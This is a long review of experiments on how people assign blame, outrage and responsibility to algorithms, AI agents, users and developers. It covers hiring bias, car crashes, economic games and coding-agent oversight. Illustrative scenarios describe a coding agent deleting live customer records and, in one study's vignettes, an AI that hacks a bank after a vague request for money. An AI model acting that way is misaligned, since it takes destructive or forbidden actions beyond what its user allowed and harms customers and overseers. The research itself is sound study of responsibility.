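Participants read that either a human recruiter or an algorithm had discriminated against women. They felt less outrage when it was the algorithm, and were less likely to hold the company responsible. They also gave a company less credit for reducing gender inequality when an algorithm had done it rather than its employees. Together, the findings suggest that people have weaker moral reactions to both good and bad acts when an algorithm does them. If people simply liked algorithms, we would expect them to praise the good result more.

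People were less outraged by the algorithm than by the recruiter, despite two factors that could have increased their outrage at the algorithm. A program could turn away thousands of women, while one recruiter might turn away hundreds. Biased hiring programs were also unusual, and people tend to condemn unusual wrongs more strongly.

Hidalgo and colleagues found a similar pattern in stories about ethnic discrimination in hiring, university admissions, pay and policing. Participants saw discrimination by a human as more intentional than discrimination by a machine in every case, and judged it morally worse in several. Most of these differences were small, and the clearest were in university admissions. Participants were also more willing to promote a person than an algorithm for correcting earlier discrimination.

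Yet participants still preferred to replace the person who had discriminated with another human rather than a machine. People can therefore be less outraged by an algorithm's decision and still feel the aversion that Bigman and Gray found, so a company should not mistake weaker outrage for approval.

### Outcomes, intentions and minds

Hidalgo and colleagues explain the pattern by proposing that people judge humans mainly by their intentions and machines mainly by the results. To test this, they modelled how wrong participants thought an act was ($W$), using their ratings of its harm ($H$) and how intentional it seemed ($I$), all on scales from 0 to 1. Leaving out the constant and the error term, the model is

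$$W = b_1 H + b_2 I + b_3 H I.$$

The last term allows harm to matter more when it seems deliberate. The researchers estimated the model separately for machines and humans:

| Who acted | $b_1$ (harm) | $b_2$ (intention) | $b_3$ (both together) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 0.345 | −0.168 | 0.303 |
| Human | 0.182 | −0.163 | 0.513 |

An increase in harm from 0 to 1 raises wrongness by $b_1 + b_3 I$. For a pure accident ($I = 0$), the increase is 0.35 for a machine and 0.18 for a human, so harm counts almost twice as much against the machine. For a fully intentional act ($I = 1$), the increase is 0.65 for a machine and 0.70 for a human. The two increases are equal when $I$ is about 0.78.

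The same figures show that intention matters for machines too. When harm is at its maximum, going from no intention to full intention adds 0.14 to the wrongness of a machine's act and 0.35 to that of a human's. So the claim that people judge machines by outcomes is a useful simplification. Hidalgo argues in Scientific American's *Why We Forgive Humans More Readily Than Machines* that if people simply preferred humans, they would have given machines a fixed penalty, and harm and intention would each have counted as much for machines as for humans.

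One weakness is that the same participants gave all three ratings after learning who had acted. Someone who distrusts driverless cars might rate a crash as more harmful for that reason, and in the model the harm would then appear to cause her disapproval. Hidalgo and colleagues admit that using these ratings together required a "heroic assumption."

Their explanation can also be checked against the other experiments.

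| Act | Whom observers judged more harshly | Does the explanation fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Swerving and killing a pedestrian | The machine | Yes, the driver meant no harm |
| Failing to evacuate a whole town | The machine | Yes, the politician meant well |
| Letting four miners die | The machine, though the replication was weak | Yes, four deaths are worse than one |
| Discriminating in hiring | The human | Yes, people suspect a bad motive |
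| Pushing someone off a footbridge | Neither | No, the human's intention should count for more |
| Keeping most of £10 | The machine | No, selfishness is usually deliberate |
| Splitting £10 equally | The machine | No, the result is fair |

The idea that people care less about a machine's intentions fits the findings on accidents and discrimination well, but it doesn't explain why they would care less. The usual explanation is that people see less of a mind in a machine. Psychologists divide perceived mind into agency, the capacity to think and plan, and experience, the capacity to feel. Bigman and Gray found that people's aversion to machines making moral decisions came partly from the belief that machines can neither fully think nor feel. Bigman and colleagues found that people were less outraged by a sexist algorithm than by a sexist person because they were less likely to believe that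 prejudice had motivated the algorithm.

A machine's apparent lack of a mind can therefore make people judge it more leniently or more harshly than a human, depending on the type of wrong. A bad motive makes an act worse and a good one can excuse it, but people attribute both less readily to a machine than to a human. Much of what angers people about discrimination is the prejudice behind it, so they are less angry when an algorithm discriminates than when a person does. A car accident involves no bad motive, so people judge the machine more harshly because they are less likely to excuse it for meaning well.

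In the car stories, participants thought the driverless car had acted slightly more intentionally than the human driver, which is odd if they thought it had no mind. Hidalgo and colleagues suggest that people put a human's accident down to bad luck and a machine's down to error. They also found that participants rated human acts as either clearly deliberate or clearly accidental, but rated most machine acts somewhere in between. People can therefore forgive a human driver almost completely, which they rarely do for a machine.

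*Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022) describes a more direct test in which researchers varied how much agency and experience people perceived in a machine. According to Chu and colleagues, perceived agency helps explain why people judge machine drivers more harshly.

Emotion seems less important. Liu and Du argued that crashes caused by machines upset people more, and that this leads people to assign more blame. Their participants reported stronger negative feelings about the machine's crash than the human's (7.81 out of 10 against 7.04). But in the newer experiment, the two crashes upset people about equally (7.38 for the machine and 7.43 for the human), and people still blamed the machine more.

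The money-sharing result is the hardest for all these explanations to account for. An unequal split is a question of fairness, like discrimination, yet observers were stricter with the machine, possibly because it acted for someone who kept the money. Niszczota and Antoniou point out that people may see a low offer from a model as its user's attempt to exploit someone while avoiding blame. Observers could then condemn the user's selfish motive even if they saw none in the model. In a hiring story, it's less obvious what the company gains by rejecting good applicants. Researchers could test this explanation by telling some participants that the company profited from the discrimination.

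### From ratings to behaviour

Nearly all of this evidence comes from vignette studies, in which participants judge an event as bystanders and know its cause. Hidalgo and colleagues defend the method partly on the grounds that most people will learn of machines' mistakes in a similar way, through news and social media. That defence is fair for studies of public opinion, but weaker for studies of how people judge their own machines, such as an engineer whose agent has deleted her customers' records.

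None of these studies measured how people judge their own acts either. If people excuse themselves more readily than they excuse strangers, their standards for their own acts and for a machine's could differ by more than these studies found.

Ratings can also differ from behaviour. Niszczota and Antoniou's raters thought it no more acceptable to refuse a low offer from a model than from a person. In an experiment by Borthakur and colleagues (2025), however, people were more likely to refuse low offers from an AI and less likely to refuse high ones. Sanfey and colleagues (2003) had found that people reacted more strongly to low offers from humans than from computers. Niszczota and Antoniou suggest that their results may differ because they measured norms rather than behaviour and used a single game instead of repeated ones. The machines have also changed, and few people in 2003 would have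 thought of a computer as making an offer on someone's behalf.

In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) tested how people treat players labelled as AI when money is at stake. They put 2,234 people into groups of three to divide 12 points over ten rounds. At least two players had to agree on a division, and they could leave the third with nothing. All the players were human, but the screen labelled some of them as AI. Because humans made every decision under the same rules, any consistent difference in earnings between labelled and unlabelled players must come from how others responded to the label.

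In groups with both labels, players labelled as AI earned an average of £0.73 a round, about 18% less than the £0.88 earned by those labelled as human. Other players left AI-labelled players out of agreements slightly more often, but most of the gap came from smaller shares in the agreements they joined. When human-labelled players faced one opponent with each label, they offered 3.33 points to the one labelled human and 2.39 to the one labelled AI in their first proposal.

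The researchers told some groups that the AI players acted independently and others that they acted for a human, but the gap was nearly the same, at £0.16 and £0.15 a round respectively. A person who sends an AI to bargain for her may therefore get worse terms, even if the other side knows that she will bear the loss. However, the experiment doesn't show that people hold an AI to a stricter standard of conduct, since players may have offered less because they expected an AI to accept less.

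Evidence on language-model agents is thin. Niszczota and Antoniou asked about language models, but only about dividing money. The studies of serious harm concern cars, robots and hiring algorithms, none of which follows a user's written instructions as a coding agent does. If the results for accidents carry over, observers will judge an agent more harshly than an engineer for deleting live data by mistake. They might judge the agent more leniently for screening job applicants unfairly.

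Language models can show the same bias as people when they are used as judges. Chu and colleagues gave the swerving story to GPT-4 in 2023, and it gave the machine an average blame score of 6.72 out of 10 and the human driver 3.80, nearly twice the gap found among people. Its answers were less consistent on the four stories by Hidalgo and colleagues. It rated the driverless car's action as more harmful, but in two of the stories it rated the car as less responsible. Newer models may answer differently. A company that uses a language model to review incidents could test it for this bias by giving it the same report twice, once naming an engineer and once naming an agent.

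## How responsible people feel after handing over a decision

Observers judge what the machine did, but the person who delegated also has to judge her own part in it. The engineer whose agent deleted the customer records had approved the command, so she helped cause the loss. She may still have felt little control over the agent, and she may feel more or less responsible than either fact would suggest. Researchers measure causal role, sense of control and felt responsibility in different ways, and delegation does not change all three equally.

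### Causing, controlling and feeling responsible

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, separate the duties that someone assigns to a person from her causal responsibility, which is how much she actually contributes to the result. They propose a formula for cases in which a program gives a yes-or-no recommendation and a person then decides:

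$$R = \frac{H(X \mid Y)}{H(X)}$$

Here $Y$ is the program's recommendation, $X$ is the person's decision, and $H$ measures uncertainty in bits. The ratio is the fraction of the uncertainty about the decision that remains once the recommendation is known. Suppose an agent labels half of its commands safe and half risky, and an engineer approves or blocks each one. If she follows the label 90% of the time, her share $R$ is 0.47. At 99% it is 0.08, and if she always follows the label it is zero, even though she is formally the one who decides.

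The formula measures independence rather than care, so an engineer who thoroughly checks every command and finds that the agent is almost always right scores close to 0, while one who decides by coin toss scores 1.

In two laboratory experiments by Douer and Meyer, the formula's predictions correlated strongly with what participants did and with how they rated their own contribution. The main exception was that people who were bad at the task relied too little on a much better program, and so took on more responsibility than was optimal. A person who feels less responsible after delegating may therefore be right, because she did less. It is harder to tell whether her sense of responsibility falls by more than her contribution did.

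Psychologists call the feeling of control the sense of agency. They measure it by asking people directly or by using an illusion called intentional binding, in which the interval between a movement and its effect seems shorter when the movement is voluntary than when it is involuntary. A longer estimate suggests a weaker sense of control. Researchers mostly measure felt responsibility with rating scales, on which people can give answers that flatter themselves.

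### Losing the sense of control

Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, put 13 people in front of a flight simulator. When another aircraft appeared on their path, they had to change course. The researchers varied how much of this the autopilot did:

| Level of automation | Chooses the new heading | Sets the heading | Presses the button to start the turn |
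|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Person | Person | Person |
| Second | Autopilot | Person | Person |
| Third | Autopilot | Autopilot | Person |
| Highest | Autopilot | Autopilot | Autopilot |

After each turn, participants estimated the delay between the start of the manoeuvre and a message reporting whether it had worked. After nine turns, they rated how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre, from 0 to 3. The estimated delays grew longer and the ratings fell with every increase in automation. Within individuals, longer estimated delays were strongly associated with lower ratings (average correlation −0.84).

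The third level closely resembles approving a coding agent's command. Participants still had to press the button before anything happened, but they felt less in control than when they had also set the heading. The sample was tiny, at 13 people, though each of them tried all four levels. Their sense of having less control was also accurate, because the autopilot had taken over more of the work.

Delegating may reduce people's sense of agency even when no machine is involved. The review *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* describes research in which people felt less agency when they ordered someone else to act than when they acted themselves.

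A weaker sense of control need not go with a weaker sense of responsibility. In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions* (2025), military cadets played drone operators who had to decide whether to attack when civilians might be harmed. Their implicit sense of agency rose in the morally difficult situations, while the responsibility they reported fell when they worked with an AI. These results come from different comparisons, so they don't contradict each other, but they show that one measure can't stand in for the other. Intentional binding may also be a poor measure of agency when the partner is a computer. *Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency* found that binding tracked the sense of agency in pairs of people but not when a person was paired with a computer.

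### Sharing a decision with a computer

If people use machines as a special excuse, they should feel less responsible after sharing a decision with a computer than with another person. Kirchkamp and Strobel (2018) tested this in *Sharing Responsibility with a Machine* with 399 people, mostly students in Jena. Dictators chose between an unfair split, with €12 for themselves and €2 for the recipient, and an equal split of €10 each. Some decided alone, while others decided with a second dictator, and the unfair split went through only if both chose it. In a third version, a computer made the second dictator's choice, picking the unfair split as often as human dictators had in earlier sessions.

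Before learning the result, dictators rated their responsibility for it from 0 to 100. Those who shared the decision with another person gave ratings 14 points lower than those who decided alone. Those who shared it with a computer gave ratings another 2.4 points lower, a difference that could easily be chance (the 95% interval runs from 8.9 points lower to 4.2 higher). Sharing with a computer therefore reduced felt responsibility by about 16 points compared with deciding alone, about as much as sharing with a person did. Neither guilt nor the share of selfish choices differed significantly between the three versions.

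The drop in felt responsibility is hard to justify by the facts, because a dictator who shared the decision could still guarantee the fair split on her own by choosing it.

One measure did differ between the human and the computer partner. Dictators felt 18.7 points more responsible for the second dictator's payment when the computer decided. But in that version the second dictator still got paid and had no say, so someone else had to look after her interests. The difference is therefore weak evidence about how people see computers.

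The main result is also less settled than it looks. The abstract of the conference version, *Sharing responsibility with a machine* (Strobel and Kirchkamp, 2017), reported a strong effect on perceived responsibility, but the journal version (Kirchkamp and Strobel, 2019) reports none.

Newer evidence points the other way. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four vignette studies about a two-member bank team that had approved loans improperly, for instance by discriminating against applicants. The human member's partner was either a human colleague or an AI. In the first study, 302 people imagined being the human member and divided the responsibility on a scale from 0 (none of it mine) to 100 (all mine). They put themselves at 48 with an AI partner and 41 with a human colleague. In the later studies, the human's share was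 9 to 14 points higher when the partner was an AI. Participants also saw the human as more autonomous than the AI, which accounted for a little under half of the effect in the study that measured it.

The difference in scales probably explains much of the conflict with Kirchkamp and Strobel, whose dictators rated their own responsibility separately. In the bank stories, any share that participants did not give to the AI went to the human. Someone who thinks a program cannot be responsible for anything has to move the slider towards herself, however little responsibility she feels. The result is good evidence that people hesitate to assign any responsibility to an AI, but weaker evidence that working with one makes them feel more responsible.

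### When the wrong is one's own

*Responsibility gaps and self-interest bias* (Dong and Bocian, 2023; in print 2024) tests whether people judge themselves by an easier standard than they apply to others who use the same machine, which neither of the two experiments above was designed to test. It reports three preregistered vignette studies with 1,259 participants.

In the first study, 391 Americans imagined that they, or a stranger called Alex, owned a self-driving Tesla. In one story, the owner picked the car's "Assertive" mode and the car hit a pedestrian. In another, the owner picked "Chill" and the car stopped in time. Participants rated how bad or good the owner should feel and how much blame or praise the owner deserved, from −50 to 50.

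In the second study, 587 Americans read that they, or a stranger called Riley, had divided $10 in a dictator game after consulting Delphi, an AI that gave moral advice. The split was either equal or $8 and $2, and Delphi had called the $8 and $2 split either ethical or unethical. In the third study, 281 people read about a person of their own gender, in place of themselves, or a person of the other gender, in place of the stranger. This person always kept $8, either with Delphi's approval or without consulting any AI.

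The table gives the average ratings for each bad outcome and for the avoided accident. The last column gives the size of the gap relative to the typical spread of individual ratings.

| Situation | Self or own gender | Stranger or other gender | Gap | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car hits a pedestrian | −32.6 | −36.0 | 3.4 | 0.17 |
| Car stops in time | 16.3 | 14.6 | 1.7 | 0.07 |
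| Kept $8, AI had called it ethical | −11.6 | −20.8 | 9.2 | 0.41 |
| Kept $8, AI had called it unethical | −18.2 | −12.9 | −5.3 | −0.22 |
| Kept $8 with AI's approval (by gender) | −0.5 | −7.6 | 7.1 | 0.29 |
| Kept $8, no AI (by gender) | −9.9 | −8.6 | −1.3 | −0.05 |

The second study is the most convincing. People were clearly more lenient towards themselves when the AI had approved the selfish split, and somewhat harsher towards themselves when it had not. They judged a stranger more harshly with the AI's approval than without it. People seem to accept the AI's approval as an excuse for themselves but hold it against others. For the fair split, they gave themselves slightly more credit than a stranger, whatever the AI had said.

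The car study is weaker because its gap of 3.4 points is small and Dong and Bocian's tests appear to count each participant's several ratings as separate observations, which would make the gap look more certain than it is. The third study found a statistically significant difference between the versions with and without AI (P = 0.03), but the separate tests printed for the two gaps seem to have been swapped. Dong and Bocian report that the main interactions explain between 1% and 3% of the variation in ratings.

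Dong and Bocian's explanation is that people assign more responsibility to the AI when the wrong is their own. The evidence for this is indirect. In the car study, participants rated the car's agency, for example how well it could sense what was happening around it, at 3.9 out of 7 when they imagined owning it and 3.5 when Alex owned it. Dong and Bocian use this rating as a proxy for responsibility. In the second study, they inferred the shift in responsibility from the effect of Delphi's advice. The inference is plausible, since the car in the car study was the same whoever owned it and participants had little other reason to rate their own higher.

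It is less clear whether an AI is a better excuse than a person, because none of these studies included a human adviser. The bank stories offer a rough check. In their fourth study, Nyilasy and colleagues had some participants judge themselves and others judge another employee in the same position. When the partner was an AI, participants gave themselves 56 points of responsibility and the other employee 64, a gap of 8. The gap was 10 when the partner was human (45 and 55). People were more lenient with themselves than with others by a similar amount in both cases, so a human partner may be as good an excuse as an AI.

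Participants never judged their own selfish act without a machine, which is a more serious gap for this report's question. The only comparison without AI concerned other people. Participants also only imagined having done wrong, so admitting it had no consequences for them.

### Handing a real moral choice to an AI

Hüholt and Szech gave participants a real choice between the mosquito net and the vitamin supplements, which they could make themselves or pass on. The table shows how many passed it on when the delegate was an AI and when it was another participant.

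| | To an AI | To another participant |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, real donation | 17.0% | 6.8% |
| Second experiment, all | 27.8% | 18.3% |
| Second experiment, real donation | 29.7% | 15.9% |
| Second experiment, hypothetical | 25.9% | 20.7% |

Real consequences made people more willing to delegate to an AI and less willing to delegate to a person. The researchers had predicted the first change but not the second, which was slightly larger. In the first experiment, half of the participants chose which donation to destroy instead of which to make, and this had no significant effect. People who found the choice very difficult delegated more than twice as often as those who found it very easy, so they probably weren't delegating because they were indifferent to the charities.

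People who delegated rated their own responsibility 0.76 points lower on a five-point scale than people who did not, and another 0.24 points lower if the delegate was an AI. But people chose whether to delegate, so those who felt less responsible from the start may have delegated more often.

The ratings of the AI's moral ability avoid this problem because the researchers compared everyone who could delegate, whether or not they did. Participants who could delegate to an AI rated its ability at 2.81 out of 5 when the donation was real and 2.63 when it was hypothetical. Those who could delegate to a person instead rated AI at 2.47 in both cases. Random assignment rules out differences in earlier opinions, so being able to hand a real decision to an AI seems to have made people think better of AI. The change is small, and even the highest average is below the middle of the scale.

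The reasons people gave in the first experiment fit this explanation. Of those who delegated to the AI, 44% said it would make a better decision, and 19% said they wanted to hand over responsibility. Among the few who delegated to a person, 4% gave the first reason and 44% the second. Participants were not told that the AI was a neural network trained to imitate the choices of people who had decided for themselves.

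This seems to reverse the aversion that Bigman and Gray found among onlookers, who much preferred a human to make moral decisions. Onlookers give up nothing by insisting on a human, because someone else has to make the choice. A decision-maker who wants a human to decide must either do it herself or pass the choice to a stranger who is no better qualified. Hüholt and Szech suggest that people find it hard to justify passing the choice to a stranger and feel that if any person decides, it should be them. An AI looks like a different way of deciding, and since people don't know how good it is, they can believe it is good enough.

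The reversal is only partial, because it affects how people rank an AI against another person as delegates. Most people still preferred to decide for themselves. In the second experiment, about 70% of those who could delegate a real choice to the AI kept the choice for themselves.

Even that may depend on how little people know about the machine. Kirchkamp and Strobel describe an experiment by Gogoll and Uhl (2016) in which people had to delegate a decision affecting someone else either to a person or to an algorithm that exactly reproduced earlier human behaviour. Only 27% chose the algorithm. Participants could compare the two options directly, which may account for some of the difference. But they also had no reason to think the algorithm would decide better, whereas Hüholt and Szech's delegators relied on that belief. This could also explain why Kirchkamp and Strobel found no special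 effect of a computer, since their participants knew that it chose as people had.

### Code that an agent wrote

Several studies have asked how programmers feel about handing work to coding agents. In *Whose Code Is It?* (Seo, Deldari and Mentis, 2026), developers worked with assistants at three levels of autonomy, from minimal help to writing all the code. They felt less responsible for the code at the medium and high levels than at the low one, though they always felt some responsibility. With the most autonomous assistant, they attributed responsibility mainly to the AI. Yet they were equally willing at all three levels to accept accountability for the code in a live system.

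*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) reports an experiment that measured students' sense of ownership, which is related to responsibility but not the same. Students who used ChatGPT considered 45% of the code they submitted their own, compared with 81% for those who had only Google. Only 2 of 29 ChatGPT users claimed sole authorship, compared with 13 of 26 in the Google group. These answers may be accurate, since ChatGPT presumably wrote much of the code.

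Some programmers keep responsibility for AI-written code by changing what they base responsibility on. Product teams interviewed for *Vibe Coding in Product Teams* (2025), a study of people who have AI build software from plain descriptions, saw responsibility as a human duty. They thought the code belonged to whoever had the idea and guided the work, not to whoever wrote it. By that standard, someone who tells the AI only the goal is still fully responsible.

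Other people assign responsibility to the machine without giving up any of their own. In *Examining the Use and Impact of an AI Code Assistant* (2024), a survey of people who used a code assistant at work, 89% said they had a responsibility to keep copyrighted material out of their code, and 96% said the assistant had that responsibility. Most respondents must have held both views, which the bank team's slider would not have let them express.

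Experienced developers often say they hold themselves to a very strict standard for code written by an agent. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) collects public statements by well-known programmers. Armin Ronacher takes responsibility for every line as if he had written it himself, and Simon Willison calls it a dereliction of duty to deliver code without proof that it works. But another developer in the collection admits, "most code I don't read."

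People who accept responsibility in principle do not always check the work. One participant in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of how people oversee coding agents, understood what the program should produce but not all of how it worked, "so I accepted the code and ran the test cases." Another accepted code because reproducing the work would have taken too long. Participants took on less responsibility when the stakes seemed low, which is sensible if they judged the stakes correctly. The engineer who approved the deletion probably misjudged them because she thought she was looking at a test table.

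## How observers divide blame among user, machine and developer

The engineer's colleagues and customers will judge the deletion too. They could blame her for approving the command, the agent for proposing it, or the outside company that built the agent. Most experiments on how people judge a machine's acts had only one actor per story, so they don't show how observers divide blame among a user, a machine and a developer. A smaller group of studies does, mostly with invented stories in which the user is a stranger.

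### An AI that robs a bank

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) gave British and American participants a story about Henry Brown, who uses a popular AI system. The AI hacks hundreds of accounts at a bank, and the bank and its customers lose millions of dollars. Participants rated the user's blame and the AI's blame on separate scales from 0 to 100, so the two ratings did not have to add up to 100.

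In the main study, the researchers varied what Brown had asked for. Between 52 and 56 people read each version.

| What Brown did | User's blame | AI's blame |
|---|---|---|
| Told the AI to make money by breaking into accounts at the bank | 87 | 47 |
| Told the AI to "generate money quickly", and it chose to hack the bank | 50 | 74 |
| Mentioned that he wanted money for a political campaign, and the AI decided by itself to get some | 49 | 73 |

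An earlier study with 50 people used the middle version and found similar results (45 for the user and 78 for the AI).

Observers blamed Brown 37 points less when he named only the goal. In the die-roll experiments, such instructions helped people cheat while still feeling honest. Observers seem to accept much of the same excuse, at least when nothing suggests that the user hoped for a crime. They blamed Brown no less when he had asked for nothing than when he had named only the goal, although with groups this small, a ten-point difference could easily have gone undetected.

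Carro and Lagnado attribute the pattern to the AI's autonomy. An AI that only follows orders carries out the user's decision, so the order largely determines the result. If the AI picks its own method, the result is much harder to predict from the request. Participants also rated Brown's ability to foresee the harm at 81 when he ordered the hacking and at 42 when he asked only for money, which fits this explanation.

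Bartling and Fischbacher's measure, which assigns responsibility by how much each party raised the probability of harm, makes a similar prediction. Suppose an AI hacks the bank 95% of the time when a user orders it to, and 10% of the time when a user asks it for quick money. If the bank was otherwise safe, the user's share of responsibility is 95% after the order and 10% after the request. In the experiment, the user got about 65% of the combined blame after the order and 40% after the request, a much smaller drop than the measure predicts.

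The wording of the stories probably exaggerated the difference, because it made Brown's guilt or innocence clearer than real instructions usually would. The version with the explicit order describes him as "a malicious user", while the version with the vague request stresses that he "didn't specifically ask it to hack a bank or commit any crime".

Next, the researchers swapped the roles. They had 160 new participants read versions in which the AI gives the instruction and Brown hacks the bank. The table compares the blame a human and an AI received for doing the same thing.

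| Role in the story | Human | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Orders the hacking | 87 | 57 |
| Hacks the bank on that order | 87 | 47 |
| Asks only for money | 50 | 26 |
| Receives that request and chooses to hack the bank | 94 | 74 |

The human got 20 to 40 more points of blame than the AI in every role. Participants had usually judged the machine more harshly in the car-crash stories, but a crash is an accident, whereas hacking a bank is deliberate. The result therefore fits the idea that intentions count for more when people judge a human. The AI's high rating for choosing to hack the bank also doesn't mean that people are especially harsh on machines, because a human who made the same choice got even more blame.

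No version had one person instruct another, so the study can't show directly whether people are blamed less for instructing a machine than for instructing an employee. Carro and Lagnado cite earlier research in which one person instructed another, and participants rated the person who carried out the instruction as more of a cause of the harm than the person who gave it. When Brown ordered the AI to hack the bank, their own participants rated Brown as more of a cause than the AI (82 versus 62). Someone who orders a crime outright may therefore be blamed more if a machine carries it out than if a human accomplice does.

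### When the developer enters the story

Carro and Lagnado ran another study, with 159 people, in which the bank stories also included the company that developed the AI. In the version with the explicit order, the developer had learned from security tests that the AI could suggest attacks on banks, but released it anyway to beat competitors. In the version with the vague request, the developer had not tested it properly. Another 160 people read versions without a developer, where the AI had two parts, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out.

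| Version | User | AI | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit order | 87 | 47 | |
| Explicit order, with developer | 88 | 49 | 78 |
| Explicit order, AI in two parts | 93 | 48 (model), 50 (tool) | |
| Vague request | 50 | 74 | |
| Vague request, with developer | 36 | 68 | 82 |
| Vague request, AI in two parts | 28 | 70 (model), 79 (tool) | |

When the user made a vague request, adding a careless developer lowered the user's blame from 50 to 36 but did not significantly change the AI's. The developer got the most blame of the three, despite being furthest from the crime. When the user gave an explicit order, adding the developer did not change the user's blame.

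The drop from 50 to 36 is only just statistically significant (P = 0.04). It also comes from comparing two separate studies, whose participants averaged about 38 and 46 years old, and people weren't randomly assigned to one story or the other. But the new story gave people an extra reason to blame Brown, because he left the AI unsupervised while he went grocery shopping. People still blamed him less, so the developer's effect may be larger than the measured drop.

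Carro and Lagnado conclude that a new human actor changes only how people judge the other humans, but their own last study makes this doubtful. Dividing the AI into two parts added no human, yet it lowered the user's blame to 28. A simpler explanation is that any additional contributor reduces the blame on a user who chose nothing harmful. Both developers had done something wrong, so the study doesn't show what happens when the developer has been careful.

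All of these results concern one fictional crime. At most 82 people read each version, so the pattern across versions is more reliable than any single number.

How human an AI seems can also affect who gets the blame. In *It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo, 2024), 180 people read about wrongs modelled on real incidents, such as a photo program that labelled Black people as gorillas. They divided 100% of the responsibility among the AI, its programmer, the company and the government. For each extra point they gave the AI on a seven-point scale of perceived mind, they assigned about 4 percentage points more responsibility to the AI and about 3 less to the company.

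People who see a mind in an AI may differ in other ways, so Joo then varied how human the AI seemed. Some participants read about a plain program, and others about "Tay", a tall 30-year-old who enjoyed hiking and had a dog. Tay got more blame than the plain program, by 0.66 points on a seven-point scale. The company did not get less, perhaps because participants now rated each party separately. In a last experiment, 101 people again divided 100% of the blame among the parties, and the company's share was lower when the AI had a name and hobbies. That difference was significant only on a one-sided test (P = 0.045), which is more lenient than a two-sided test.

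An AI that seems human gets more blame, but this probably doesn't help the company that made it. The company's share of the blame fell only when the shares had to add up to 100%, and in all three experiments the company still got more blame than the AI.

### Punishment with real money

Participants in these studies could blame anyone without consequences for anyone. In *Hiding Behind Machines*, Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022) instead let people change the pay of someone whose decision had affected them. Their experiment also compares how observers treat someone who fails at a task herself with how they treat someone who delegates it, a comparison that most of this literature lacks.

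The researchers gave 149 participants at a German university ten picture puzzles. Each participant then chose whether her own answers or a delegate's would determine another participant's bonus. The delegate was another participant for about half of them and an algorithm that made as many mistakes as people did for the rest. The researchers drew one answer at random and paid the bonus only if it was correct.

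The people whose bonus was at stake could raise or lower the decision-maker's pay by up to €4. They stated in advance what they would do in each case. On average they rewarded the decision-maker even after a failure, so "less punishment" here means a larger reward.

| Result and available delegate | Used her own answers | Delegated |
|---|---|---|
| Failure, person | €0.73 | €0.83 |
| Failure, algorithm | €0.85 | €1.30 |
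| Success, person | €2.03 | €2.09 |
| Success, algorithm | €2.38 | €2.70 |

After a failure, people who had delegated to the algorithm got about 45 cents more than people who had relied on their own answers (P = 0.04). People who had delegated to another person got only 10 cents more, a difference that could easily be chance. Feier and colleagues conclude that machines may help people evade punishment.

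The evidence is weaker than it looks because a significant result for the algorithm and a non-significant one for the person do not prove that the two differ. The researchers did not test that difference directly, and a rough calculation from their published figures suggests that a gap of 35 cents would appear by chance about one time in five. People who delegated to the algorithm also got 32 cents more after a success, though this wasn't statistically significant. Observers may have liked the decision to use the algorithm whether or not it worked.

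Participants didn't seem to expect leniency. When the delegate was an algorithm, 56% delegated, compared with 46% when it was a person, but the difference could be due to chance. People mainly delegated when they thought they had done badly on the puzzles.

In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025) had decision-makers choose between keeping 100 points and keeping 60 while giving 40 to a project that offsets carbon emissions. Some first read advice from a person or from GPT-4. A representative sample of 633 Americans then decided how much to punish the decision-makers. Each evaluator could spend up to 20 of their own points, and each point spent took three from the decision-maker.

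Evaluators spent an average of 5.41 points punishing selfish people who had received no advice. They spent 4.35 if a person had recommended the selfish option and 4.33 if GPT-4 had, so selfish advice from either source reduced punishment by about a fifth. Evaluators punished selfish people who had ignored advice to be generous more than those who had received no advice, again with no significant difference between human and AI advisers (6.21 and 6.03 points).

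The 95% interval for the effect of GPT-4's selfish advice, compared with a person's, runs from 0.34 points less punishment to 0.30 points more. The advice itself lowered punishment by about one point, so any extra leniency or severity towards people who follow an AI is probably much smaller than that. This is much better evidence of no difference than a small experiment could provide.

The same evaluators held people who followed selfish AI advice slightly more responsible than people who followed selfish human advice, but did not pay to punish them more. On a scale from 0 (all the decision-maker's responsibility) to 100 (all the adviser's), they put responsibility at 35.7 for AI advice and 37.8 for human advice. Leib and colleagues suggest several reasons, including that the difference was too small to be worth paying for. They also note that evaluators had to divide responsibility on the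 scale but could punish only the decision-maker.

These two experiments conflict less than their conclusions suggest. People who follow advice still make the final choice, which people who delegate give up. Feier and colleagues also studied mistakes that brought the decision-maker no gain, whereas the decision-makers in the advice experiment had enriched themselves at a charity's expense. Bartling and Fischbacher's dictators profited from an unfair split too, yet delegating protected them, though delegating to a person protected them more than delegating to a die.

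None of these experiments shows whether a language model would protect a selfish principal from blame as well as a human delegate does, or only as well as a die roll does. The bank stories suggest that this depends on what the model decides. When the model followed an explicit order, it took little blame off the user, but when the model chose the crime, observers blamed it most.

### A person who could have stopped it

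Unlike Brown, who never saw the AI's plan, an engineer who answers a permission prompt has a chance to reject it. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018), in *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, studied a similar position using stories about cars with two drivers. One drives, while the other monitors and can take over. In some stories, the driver is on a safe course until the monitor wrongly swerves and kills a pedestrian. In others, the driver hits and kills a pedestrian after the monitor fails to intervene.

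When only one party made a mistake, participants blamed it about as much whether it was the human or the machine. In the first study, with 786 people, the estimated ratings were 86 for a human who had made the mistake and 82 for a machine. When both had made a mistake, participants blamed the human more than the machine. The next table shows the ratings from the second study, in which 382 people judged cars with shared control.

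| Who drove and who monitored | Human | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Machine drove, human monitored | 70 | 60 |
| Human drove, machine monitored | 73 | 49 |

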